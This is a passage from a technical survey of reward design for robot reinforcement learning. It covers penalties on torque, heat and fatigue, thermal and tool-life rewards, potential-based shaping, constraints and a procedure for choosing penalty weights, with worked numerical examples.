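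Neither approach accounts for harm to other people or objects. A robot that pulls a glass pitcher off a table survives, and its battery and motors stay close to their set points. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) links one agent's internal state to another's so that the first has a reason to help the second, and tests this in a minimal simulated version of an experiment on altruism in monkeys. The method would give a robot a reason to help people only if it could sense how they were doing, and it would not protect objects such as the pitcher.

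## Penalising heat, load and material fatigue

Robots can rarely measure damage directly, like the wear on a gear, so engineers penalise its causes, such as force, heat and repeated stress. The simplest penalties use quantities that the robot can calculate at every step. Newer ones use predictions of how hot a motor will get or how soon a part will break.

### Torque, power and smoothness

Reward functions for walking robots usually include several small penalties on how the joints move. In the table, τ is the torque in a joint, q̇ its speed, q̈ its acceleration and *a* the policy's command to it. Each formula sums over all joints.

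| Penalty | Typical formula | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Σ τ² | Motor heat and strain on the joint |
| Power | Σ (τq̇)² | Battery drain |
| Joint acceleration | Σ q̈² | Jolts to gears and bearings |
| Change of action | Σ (*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁)² | Jerky commands |
| Second difference of action | Σ (*a*ₜ − 2*a*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ₋₂)² | Shaking |

*FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a walking robot with an arm to cope with faults, uses the first four. Squared torque approximates the heat a motor produces, because the current in an electric motor is about proportional to its torque and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. A joint that pushes twice as hard therefore produces about four times the heat.

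The last two penalties treat steady movement differently. If a command rises by 0.1 per step, the change-of-action penalty is 0.01 per step. A command that flips between +0.05 and −0.05 also changes by 0.1 per step, so it gets the same penalty even though it makes the joint shake. The second difference is 0 for the steady movement and 0.2 for the shaking, so the penalty based on it penalises only the shaking.

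The weights on these penalties can look very small. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, by Qian, Wan and colleagues, gives up to 1 point per step for following the commanded speed and penalises squared joint acceleration with a weight of 0.00000025. If all twelve joints accelerate at 100 radians per second squared, the robot loses 0.03 points. The paper doesn't tie this weight to an estimate of how much acceleration shortens a gearbox's life.

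Feet often have their own penalties because every step ends in an impact. *HuMBLE* (2026) penalises feet for sliding on the ground and for jerk, the rate at which a foot's acceleration changes. For *Olaf*, a 15-kilogram walking robot of the animated snowman, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) penalised sudden changes in the vertical speed of the feet. They capped the penalty because the physics engine sometimes produces huge jumps in speed at contact, which can destabilise learning. They wanted quieter footsteps and report noticeably less noise. Softer landings should also reduce the kind of wear that Lupu and colleagues found on their small robot's foot tips, but Müller and colleagues didn't measure wear.

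A penalty on power is hard to set for a robot that moves at many speeds, because running takes more power than walking. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, reward low energy use per distance instead:

*r* = exp(−*P* / (1000|*v*| + 500|ω|))

*P* is the total power of the joints in watts, *v* the forward speed and ω the turning speed. A robot that uses 100 watts at 0.5 metres per second and one that uses 400 watts at 2 metres per second both use 200 joules per metre, so both earn a reward of 0.82. A plain penalty on watts would be four times as large for the faster robot, encouraging it to slow down.

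Without this term, the Unitree Go1 robot learned to bounce on all four legs at every speed. With it, the robot walked at low speeds, trotted from about 1.1 metres per second and, above 1.7, left the ground between steps, although nobody had specified these gaits. When Liang and colleagues raised the term's weight from 1 to 1.5 in simulation, the robot stopped moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second.

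Saving energy protects the battery but not always the motors. A motor holding a joint still under load does no mechanical work, so the power penalty is zero, but the current still heats its windings. The heating coefficient that Ségas and colleagues measured on the Unitree Go2 implies that a hip motor holding 10 newton-metres produces about 49 watts of heat. At 80 °C it produces about 60 watts, because the resistance of copper rises with temperature.

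### Heat in a single joint

A robot shuts down when its hottest motor reaches the limit, even if the others are cool, so a penalty on total torque or energy targets the wrong quantity. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. The wheels can't steer, and the legs gradually splay outwards as the robot rolls forward. The hip motors have to resist this, and they cool poorly because they sit inside the body.

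Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a policy that lifts each foot about twice a second as the robot rolls, so the legs can return to their normal position. They compared it with the manufacturer's controller at 1 metre per second in air of about 28 °C. The manufacturer's controller overheated a motor after 34 minutes. With the new policy, the hottest motor levelled off at about 60 °C, and the robot was still going after 51 minutes. The new policy reduced average squared torque in the hips from 20.5 to 7.8 but raised the total over all the joint groups from 40.3 to 46.3, so a penalty on total squared torque would have favoured the manufacturer's controller.

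The reward penalised uneven torque across the four legs and abrupt reversals in the commands, but included no temperature term. When the researchers cut the weights on these two penalties to a third and a fifth of their original values, the robot learned to roll without lifting its feet in all three training runs. The foot-lifting policy couldn't climb stairs with 13-centimetre steps, so they kept a second policy for stairs.

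The robot then completed a 2.8-kilometre outdoor course in all six attempts, whereas the manufacturer's controller had overheated on both of its runs there. But those two runs were in October at 25 to 27 °C, and the six successful ones were in December at 7 to 13 °C. The test at 28 °C is therefore better evidence, although it included only one run with each controller.

### Why a temperature reward teaches so little

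Many robots have a temperature sensor in every motor, but penalising high temperatures gives a good gait and a damaging one almost the same reward during training. This is because motors warm slowly, while a training attempt often lasts only about 20 seconds. Ségas and colleagues put the heat capacity of a Go2 motor at about 421 joules per degree. An extra 10 watts for 20 seconds amounts to 200 joules, which warms the motor by about half a degree. If the robot kept walking the same way, the motor would eventually end up about 20 degrees hotter.

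Penalising the rate of warming is more responsive, but the penalty then depends on the motor's current temperature as well as the gait. Suppose a gait would eventually heat a motor to 80 °C, and the motor closes 1/900 of the remaining gap each second. At 30 °C, the motor warms by 0.056 °C per second. At 75 °C, the same gait warms it by only 0.0056 °C per second, so the penalty is a tenth as large when the motor is close to overheating.

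Müller and colleagues dealt with this by using a barrier function. Their robot has a heavy head on a thin neck under a costume, and its small neck motors often overheated in early tests. They gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and required that

Ṫ ≤ γ(*T*_max − *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, Ṫ its rate of change, *T*_max the limit and γ a positive number. A cool motor may warm quickly, but one at its limit may not warm at all. The penalty is the amount by which the motor exceeds the allowed rate.

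Qian and colleagues applied the same penalty to all twelve motors of a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. Ordinary simulators don't model heat, so the team added equations for heat flow between the motors, the onboard computer and the air. They started many training attempts with motors near the 60 °C limit and added random loads and pushes, because otherwise the motors would rarely have become hot enough for the penalty to apply.

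Even so, most of the penalty depends on the motor's temperature at the start of an attempt. With γ = 0.35, a motor at 62 °C incurs a penalty of 0.7 from its temperature alone, and the policy can hardly change that temperature in 20 seconds. If the motor's heat capacity is similar to the Go2's, another 10 watts of heating adds only about 0.024 to the penalty. Qian and colleagues limited this effect by treating temperatures below 55 °C as 55 °C and those above 65 °C as 65 °C.

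The trained robot stood higher and tilted its body more. In simulation, this posture let the same joint torque produce more upward force, so the legs needed less torque to carry the load. The robot kept this conservative posture even when its motors were cool.

### A second network that acts when motors are hot

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, argue that one network can't easily learn both an agile style for cool motors and a gentle one for hot motors. When they added a temperature penalty to an ordinary policy and kept training it on stairs and slopes, the robot ended up standing still.

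They therefore trained two networks. They trained the first to walk on varied terrain without any temperature terms, then froze it. The second receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to each joint command, an arrangement called a *residual policy*. A penalty on the squared size of the corrections keeps them near zero unless heat makes them worthwhile.

The temperature term multiplies each motor's rate of warming by a factor that grows exponentially with temperature, and a motor that cools earns a reward. In the printed formula, the factor is 1 up to the 60 °C limit, about 2 at 62 °C and 5.8 at 65 °C, but according to the text it starts rising at about 50 °C. Engineers copying the method would need to determine which is right.

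The researchers simulated 300 runs each on stairs and slopes at several starting temperatures. With motors at 30 °C, the residual policy did as well as the ordinary walking policy. With motors at 58 °C, the ordinary policy overheated in about 70% of runs, and the residual policy in under 10%. But the residual policy achieved this mostly by turning away from the planned path, which it did in about 70% of runs on stairs and 45% on slopes. Turning sideways on a staircase could make a delivery robot fall.

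### Penalising the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues avoid the delay by penalising where the motors are heading. When a robot walks steadily, each motor's final temperature depends on its average torque and speed, and one cycle of the gait is enough to determine both. At each step in training, the method works as follows:

1. Average each joint's squared torque and speed over about a second.
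2. Use a heat model of the robot to calculate the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot walked like this indefinitely in a 30 °C room.
3. Rescale the results so that 40 °C becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, and count anything below 40 °C as 0.
4. Combine the twelve numbers into one penalty that depends mostly on the largest.

The policy never receives a temperature as input. In the heat model, walking faster increases air cooling, so the model uses the commanded speed instead of the actual speed. Otherwise, a robot could presumably lower its penalty by walking faster than commanded.

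The last step uses a *power mean*, which raises each number to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*th root. Suppose one gait leaves one joint at 0.9 (a motor temperature of 76 °C) and the other eleven at 0.2 (48 °C), while another leaves all twelve at 0.3 (52 °C).

| | One joint at 0.9, eleven at 0.2 | All twelve at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Power mean, *p* = 20 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

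The plain mean favours the gait with the hot joint, while the power mean strongly favours the even one. Using only the maximum would have a similar effect to the power mean, but the learning algorithm would get feedback about only one joint at a time. Penalising the variance between joints would be worse, because the robot could reduce the variance by heating the cool joints.

The method depends on the heat model, which Ségas and colleagues fitted to two runs of over four hours each on one robot. Temperature readings alone can't determine the model's scale, since a motor with twice the heat capacity, twice the heating and twice the cooling would show the same temperatures, so they also measured electrical power. Without the power data, the model's estimate of the robot's idle power was 18 watts, compared with 44 watts measured. The full model predicted motor temperatures to within about 1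 °C on average in runs outside the fitting data, some of them on a second robot.

The new penalty made the older terms for joint power, the distribution of power between joints and body height unnecessary, so the researchers dropped them. The robot still stood tall without the height term because straighter legs need less torque at the knee.

They also trained a stronger comparison policy by adding a penalty on squared torque, with the largest weight at which robots still learned to walk on every terrain. In simulation with a 5-kilogram load, the hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C with the ordinary policy, 80 °C with the extra torque penalty and 72 °C with the thermal reward. The torque penalty alone thus gave 51 of the 59 degrees of improvement. When its weight was halved, the thermal reward did no better than the torque penalty.

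On stairs, the thermal reward made the robot's speed differ from the command by 18 to 19% more than with the ordinary policy, an increase of about 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second at a commanded 0.8. The extra torque penalty led to similar increases, so the larger error probably comes from using less torque, whichever reward causes it. On uphill slopes the thermal policy finished closer to its intended position than the ordinary one.

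### Endurance on real robots

All three designs worked on a physical robot. In each test, the researchers compared a policy trained with a thermal reward with one trained without it:

| Test | Without the thermal reward | With the thermal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues: A1, 3 kg load, flat ground | Stopped after about 7 minutes | Walked for over 26 minutes, until the battery ran out |
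| Wan and colleagues: A1, 3 kg load, 650 m outdoor route | Overheated after about 5 minutes, less than halfway | Finished the route in about 13 minutes |
| Ségas and colleagues: Go2, 5 kg load, flat ground | Shut down after 19 minutes (1.1 km) | Walked for 174 minutes (10.0 km), until the battery ran out |
| Ségas and colleagues: Go2, no load, factory circuit with stairs | Shut down after 25 laps (111 minutes) | Completed 47 laps (193 minutes) before the battery ran out |

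Each comparison consists of one reported run per policy. Qian and colleagues worked outdoors and couldn't start both runs with the motors at the same temperature, and a motor that starts warmer reaches its limit sooner. Wan and colleagues' robot finished its route in 13 minutes with its hottest motor below 50 °C, so it could probably have continued. But its motors never reached the temperatures at which the simulated robot turned off the stairs.

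Ségas and colleagues tested the thermal policy in a warmer room than the ordinary policy, at 26 °C versus 22 °C on flat ground and 25 °C versus 23 °C on the circuit. The warmer room put the thermal policy at a disadvantage, so it can't explain the gain. Part of the gain came from saving energy, since the loaded robot drew 142 watts with the thermal policy and 244 with the ordinary one.

The hardware comparison is weak because Ségas and colleagues didn't run the policy with the extra torque penalty on the real robot. That policy was predicted to reach 80 °C, below the shutdown threshold of about 86 °C, so it might also have walked until the battery was empty, though with less margin. The hardware results show that accounting for heat makes a very large difference, but not whether using predicted temperatures works better than a simple torque penalty with a well-chosen weight.

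These tests measured how long a robot worked before it had to stop. The automatic shutdown protects the motors, so an overheated robot may be undamaged. None of the researchers measured whether cooler motors have a longer service life.

### Making a tool last longer

Material fatigue builds up even more slowly than heat, and no sensor measures it as directly as a thermometer measures temperature. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to use simple tools in ways that make them last longer. The arm used a 3D-printed plastic tool either to push a 2-kilogram cylinder to a target or to press a door handle and pull the door open.

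After each simulated attempt, the researchers calculated how much of the tool's life that attempt had used. *Finite element analysis* divides the tool into many small pieces and computes the stress in each as the forces change. The stress usually rises and falls irregularly, so an algorithm called *rainflow counting* breaks it into separate swings. A curve measured for the material shows how many swings of each size it can survive, and the Palmgren–Miner rule adds up the fractions of life used by the swings of each size.

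Suppose the stress at a weak point rises to 30 megapascals during one use, drops to 10, returns to 30 and then falls to zero. Rainflow counting gives one swing of 30 and one of 20. If the material survives 1,000 swings of 30 or 10,000 swings of 20, the damage is

1/1,000 + 1/10,000 = 0.0011

and the tool can do the same job about 1/0.0011 − 1 ≈ 908 more times. If the arm held the tool differently, so that the same point went through two swings of 20, the damage would be 0.0002 and about 4,999 uses would remain. The method repeats this for every piece and takes the shortest life, because the tool fails when any part of it does.

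A tool may last for thousands of uses, but a single use is enough to estimate how many. This estimate solves the problem of delay in much the same way as predicting a motor's final temperature does.

The arm receives the reward for tool life at the end of an attempt, and only if it completed the task. Without this requirement, the arm could preserve the tool by never touching anything. Training credits earlier steps with part of the reward. In a pushing attempt, for example, a step ten steps before the end gets about 60%.

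It is hard to turn the number of remaining uses into a reward because nobody knows beforehand what number is good for a given tool. Wu and colleagues first consider a fixed formula, 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the remaining number of uses. In the example this gives 0.9989 for 908 uses and 0.9998 for 4,999, a difference that would barely affect learning. Their *adaptive reward normalisation* compares each result with up to 500 recent ones. It sets 0 near the 5th percentile and 1 near the 95th, and adjusts these bounds gradually so that the reward doesn't jump. If the bounds were 500 and 5,000 uses, the two ways of holding the tool would earn 0.09 and 1.00. In the tests, all four tools lasted longer with the adaptive version than with the fixed formula.

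Wu and colleagues also trained a policy that minimised torque at the end of the arm. It lengthened the life of some tools but did poorly with one, because torque is only a rough substitute for fatigue and a contact that needs little torque can still concentrate stress in a thin part.

In simulation, the method extended tool life by 1.33 to 8.01 times in the pushing task and by 4.61 and 6.49 times in the door task, compared with a policy that considered only the task. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 12.54, but no reported result supports it, and the abstract gives 8.01.

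They then used the trained policies on a real arm until the tools broke, with three trials for each combination:

| Task and tool | Uses before breaking, task reward only | Uses before breaking, with the tool-life reward | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 2.0 times |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 | over 3 times |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 | over 3 times |
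| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.6 times |

"Over" means that the researchers stopped the test before the tool broke. The improvement is large compared with the variation between trials, which makes this some of the strongest hardware evidence for any durability reward. The tools also broke about where the simulation had predicted. The simulation predicted the size of the gain less accurately. Door tool 2 lasted 6.49 times as long in simulation but only 1.6 times as long in reality, possibly because Wu and colleagues cut small notches into the real tools to make them break sooner.

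The tool-life reward is auxiliary, not intrinsic, because it depends on stresses inside the tool that the robot can't sense. The arm therefore can't recalculate the reward during real work, and it uses the same technique on a new tool as on one that is nearly worn out.

An engineer may want a part to last for a planned time rather than as long as possible. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (Jha, Weber and colleagues, 2019) penalised the gap between a part's predicted remaining life and a planned one. In simulation, a motor's shaft wore out in 3.4 seconds at full voltage. The learned controller ran the motor gently enough that the shaft reached its wear limit at about 9 seconds, as planned. The example is very simple, but the idea suits a robot whose parts should last until a scheduled service, because making them last longer would only slow its work.

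### Working with weakened joints

Robot joints eventually weaken, even with careful use. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, train policies to keep working when that happens. They give each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the policy's command by it, so a joint with a health of 0.5 carries out half of each command. A second network, HealthNet, learns to estimate these values from the last ten observations and commands, using the true values from the simulator as training targets. After training, the policy relies on HealthNet's estimates instead of the true values.

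The most important comparison is with a policy trained on the same weakened joints but without the health estimates. On the Go2 on flat ground, that policy scored 18.2, compared with 12.4 for an ordinary policy and 36.1 for the full method. For a robot arm stacking cubes, the success rates were 11.1% without the estimates, 12.2% for the ordinary policy and 27.4% for the full method. Estimating each joint's health improved performance more than training on weakened joints did. Replacing the separate estimates with one overall health value reduced performance by about 18%.

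The paper's largest gain, 928% on the two-legged robot Cassie, reflects how badly the ordinary policy did with six to eight weakened joints, scoring 3.94 against the method's 40.50. The method wasn't always better, and with the arm it beat the ordinary policy in 81.8% of the conditions tested.

All the tests were in simulation and used a simple model of how joints lose strength. For the Go2 and Cassie, the health value scales how far a joint moves from its default angle. A joint with a health of 0 is therefore still commanded to hold that angle, so it behaves more like a locked joint than a limp one. Zhang and colleagues plan to add locked joints and delayed responses, and to test on real hardware.

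Such a policy tolerates wear but does not prevent it, and could even speed it up. Suppose four legs share a robot's weight equally and one knee weakens until that leg carries only half its share. If the other three take up the rest, each carries about 17% more. Their motors then produce about 36% more heat if torque rises in proportion. Parts made of the material in the tool example would last less than half as many cycles under 17% more stress. Zhang and colleagues measured task scores and success rates, not the load on the healthy joints, so the size of this effect is unknown.

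A penalty on heat or fatigue could limit the extra load but make the robot slower or less steady. The health estimates could also prompt a repair, which would be useful because a robot that compensates well for a failing knee may show its owner few other signs of a fault.

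## Combining the safety term with the task reward

How to combine an extra reward term with the task reward depends on the term's purpose. Some terms, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal, should only speed up learning, while safety terms, such as penalties for heat, danger or wear, are usually meant to change the robot's final behaviour. If an engineer confuses the two, a term meant to speed up learning can distort that behaviour, and a safety term may have no lasting effect.

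### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for arriving and nothing else, with a discount factor of 0.9. The narrow passage takes two steps and the wide corridor takes four. The reward comes on the last step, so at the start the passage is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 points and the corridor is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. An engineer who wants the robot to take the corridor could deduct 2 points when it enters the passage. The passage is then worth 7 points, so the robot takes the corridor instead.

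Potential-based shaping adds the same deduction in a different form:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

As before, Φ is a score of the state, here called its *potential*. Suppose Φ is −2.22 in the passage and 0 everywhere else. Entering the passage still gives 0.9 × (−2.22) − 0 = −2. Leaving it gives 0 − (−2.22) = +2.22, which is discounted to 2 points at the start because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so the passage is still worth 9 points and the robot still takes it.

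The same cancellation happens on every route. Over a trip of *T* steps, the discounted shaping terms are

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(*s*_T₋₁)]

In the sum, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the robot's policy can't affect its starting state, and the other term goes to zero as *T* grows if the potential is bounded. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), along with the classical result that no other form guarantees it.

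*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits Grześ with pointing out that the robot can influence where a trip ends, so the leftover γᵀΦ(*s*_T) can favour one policy over another. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every trip. But with a safety term, if the delivery robot crashes in the passage and the trip ends there, the crash step gives it +2.22, which cancels the penalty in full.

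So a potential can affect only how the robot learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are the potentials. In the example, the robot in effect starts with a low estimate of the passage's value. It will probably enter the passage less often early in training, when it steers worst, so learning may be safer. With enough experience, though, it learns that the passage is quicker and uses it.

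If the task reward ignores damage, no policy-preserving term can make the best policy careful, so the reward that defines the best policy must include a direct penalty for damage. A potential can then help the robot learn from that penalty, for example by giving an early warning based on a fear model. Ng and colleagues suggested using the value of the best policy as the potential when it is known, because it gives the robot immediate feedback on how good each state is.

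### Potentials on a running humanoid

The proof assumes that learning finds the best policy, which real training rarely does. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated MIT Humanoid learning to run. Their baseline reward encouraged following speed commands and penalised torque, jerky actions and joint limits. They added three terms, for keeping the torso upright, the body 0.6 metres high and the legs symmetrical. One version rewarded these directly, and the other used them as potentials. They trained each version ten times.

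The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they cut the variance between training runs by about half, to 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for the baseline alone. The clearest benefit appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each extra term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The robots with potentials ran about equally well across the range. When the direct terms had large weights, the robots ran worse in order to collect the extra reward. A large reward for an upright torso did the most harm, because a runner has to lean into turns.

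With the direct terms, the body's average height was 0.596 metres, close to the requested 0.6. With the potentials it was 0.639. The theory predicts this looser match, since a potential guides the robot without holding it to the target. But the potentials also changed the final gait. Robots trained on the baseline alone ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of extra term corrected this. In practice, a potential can therefore make a robot steadier by steering it away from a poor solution it would otherwise settle on.

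Part of the effect may come from a change to the formula. Jeon and colleagues found that training became unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there. The delivery robot shows one way discounting can cause trouble. If it stands still in the passage, the discounted term gives it 0.9 × (−2.22) + 2.22 = +0.22 points per step, a small bonus for staying in danger. Setting γ to 1 in the term removes this bonus, but also the guarantee, because the robot then keeps a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ(*s*′) on each step. Here γ is the discount factor used elsewhere in training, which was 0.99, so this reward is 1% of the potential.

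Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, had less success with potential-based shaping. They compared several ways of using hand-designed rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, and both generally did worse than the hand-designed reward by itself. The difference from the humanoid result is probably due to the task rewards. The humanoid received useful feedback on its speed at every step, while in most of Lee and colleagues' tasks the robot received 1 point for success and 0 otherwise, so it needed much more help to learn.

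### Extensions to intrinsic rewards

The original theorem covers potentials that depend only on the current state, but many intrinsic rewards depend on more. A torque penalty depends on the action, and a curiosity bonus depends on everything the robot has seen. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes how Wiewiora and colleagues handle actions, by giving each state-action pair its own potential. The learned values are then off by a different amount for each action, so the robot has to add the potential back whenever it chooses an action.

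Forbes, Gupta and colleagues handle intrinsic rewards that depend on history with a method called *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM). The robot receives the intrinsic reward until the last step of an episode, when the algorithm subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. The best policy stays the same as long as the reward at each step doesn't depend on what the robot does later. They exclude empowerment because it doesn't meet this condition. An empowerment score that depends only on the current state, such as the reachable volume in C-STEP, could still serve directly as a potential.

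PBIM was tested with exploration bonuses in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the largest bonus tested, the agent reached a stable solution after 1.3 million training steps with PBIM and 6.1 million with the ordinary bonus. Its routes with PBIM averaged 51 steps instead of 62. Without any bonus, it never learned the task. PBIM needed a second correction, subtracting the average bonus at each step, because otherwise the agent learned to treat places it reached late in an episode as bad.

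PBIM fails in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards count for so much less that the algorithm has to deduct about 23,000 points on the last of 1,000 steps to cancel one point of bonus reward from the first. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes of driving. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, where the agent never scored a point with PBIM. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) had developed a more general version that can take each reward back after a fixed delay. Even with the best delay for the game, one step, the agent scored lower than it did with the ordinary bonus.

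The 2025 method, ADOPS, leaves the intrinsic reward alone unless it would change which action is best. The algorithm estimates future task and intrinsic rewards separately. If an action that is worse for the task looks at least as good once the intrinsic reward is included, the algorithm lowers that action's intrinsic reward until it looks worse again. In the passage example, the penalty of 2 leaves the passage worth 7 points and the corridor 7.29. An ideal version of ADOPS would deduct slightly more than 0.29 from the corridor, and the robot would go back to the passage, which is what a safety engineer would have added the penalty to prevent.

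ADOPS provably leaves the best policies unchanged, assuming accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing its behavior in one state would clearly improve it. All three versions of ADOPS beat the earlier policy-preserving methods in Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 training runs each. Only the version that phased in the correction was significantly better than the ordinary exploration bonus.

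Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat everything the robot has learned so far as part of its state, so a potential can score knowledge as well as position. Their model is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which an agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in. They prove that if one learning system is training another to explore well, any potential of this kind leaves the best way of exploring unchanged. They also prove a result for an ordinary robot learning a single policy. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, it can rise only so far, so late in training it can no longer make a bad policy look much better than a good one.

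They tested the second result on Mountain Car, a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. When the reward included the car's distance from the bottom, the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the extra reward. Using the distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but didn't help the car learn. Using the greatest distance reached so far in training as the potential worked best. The car explored further, reached the goal sooner and didn't exploit the reward.

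Lidayan and colleagues classify penalties for exceeding joint limits as corrections for excessive optimism, because a learner that starts out ignorant overrates risky states. This view of a safety term is helpful if damage eventually lowers the task reward, for instance because a robot with a broken knee delivers fewer parcels. If episodes are too short for the damage to affect the reward, the robot isn't too optimistic about it, and a correction that preserves the best policy for the task won't protect the knee.

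### Changing behaviour on purpose

The usual way to change a robot's behaviour is to add a weighted safety term to the task reward, giving *r* + *wF*, where *r* is the task reward, *F* is the safety term and *w* is its weight. This is simple, but a small change in the weight can have a large effect or none. In the original figures for the delivery robot, the passage averages 110 points and the corridor 80 before any collision penalty, and the two routes break even at a penalty of 600. The robot therefore takes the passage on every trip if the penalty is 599 and the corridor on every trip if it is 601. C-STEP instead multiplies the two rewards, so the safety effect grows with the task reward and is weakest where that reward is small.

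A constraint lets the engineer state the acceptable amount of harm instead. The robot maximises its task reward subject to a limit, such as one collision per hundred trips. Algorithms often enforce this with a penalty weight that rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. In the example, the weight would settle near 600, where both routes earn the same combined reward. The best policy would then take the passage on one trip in five, which gives 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 collisions per trip and an average of 86 points. This might surprise an owner, because the limit applies to the average and each trip through the passage is as risky as before.

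Constraints make rewards easier to design because many limits have physical units and appear in a robot's specifications. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) used constraints to train six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot to walk on difficult terrain, in simulation and on real hardware, with only three reward coefficients to tune. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) allows different limits in training and deployment, so an operator could tighten them for a new site. But some goals, such as low energy use and smooth motion, have no natural limit, and Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani argue in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) that these are better treated as quantities to optimize.

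Lee and colleagues constrain task performance instead. Their algorithm, HEPO, trains one policy on the hand-designed reward alone and a second on both that reward and the task reward, and requires the second to do at least as well on the task as the first. Over the 29 tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the hand-designed reward. This constraint protects the robot's usefulness when an extra term is badly designed, but it doesn't limit harm.

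Early termination is another way to enforce a limit. In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations, 2024), breaking a limit during training may end the episode, in which case the robot loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards. If those rewards are worth 100 points, a 5% chance of termination lowers its expected return by 5 points. The method needs only small changes to a standard learning algorithm and no extra computation. Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, learned to cross difficult terrain this way. As with any early termination, this discourages violations only if the robot's future rewards are positive.

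### Learning the task first

A penalty can also stop a robot from learning its job at all. Early in training, the robot earns almost no task reward because it can't yet do the task, but every movement already costs it something. The easiest improvement is to stay still. Freitag and colleagues avoid this with two stages. Their reward is

*r* = (1 − *w*) × (task terms) + *w* × (behaviour terms)

In the first stage, *w* is 0. When the task reward stops improving, the algorithm gradually raises *w* to its final value. It stores the two parts of the reward separately, so it can recalculate the rewards for old experience with the new weight and keep learning from it.

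They tested the method in simulation on 12 standard control tasks, a mobile robot and four robot-arm tasks, with behaviour terms such as penalties for jerk and effort. The figures below are average success rates for two learning algorithms.

| Test | Full reward from the start | Task first, then full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks, *w* = 0.25 | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, average over *w* = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 52.4% | 65.8% |

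The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough to learn the task, and a slower rise in *w* tended to work slightly better. But at *w* = 0.75, where the reward is mostly penalty, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with either method.

Adding reward terms in stages does not always work. Freitag and colleagues mention a study of autonomous trucks by Pathare and colleagues, in which adding the terms in three stages was largely ineffective. Adding a penalty late can also make a robot stand still, as Wan and colleagues' temperature penalty did. A first stage without safety terms should be run in a simulator, because a real robot would collide with things without losing any reward.

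### Setting the weight

The published tests suggest a procedure for choosing a weight:

1. Train on the task reward alone and record the harm in physical units, such as collisions per trip or the temperature of the hottest motor. If the robot can't learn the task at this point, the safety weight isn't the problem.
2. Estimate the break-even weight, which is the task reward that the careful behaviour gives up divided by the harm it avoids. For the delivery robot this is 30 points divided by 0.05 collisions, or 600.
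3. Check the sign and size of each term by calculating it for one safe and one dangerous movement.
4. Train with weights from about a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate, with several runs at each.
5. Compare task success and physical harm separately. Choose a weight whose neighbours give similar results, because a weight that works only at one exact value may fail after a small change to the robot or simulator.

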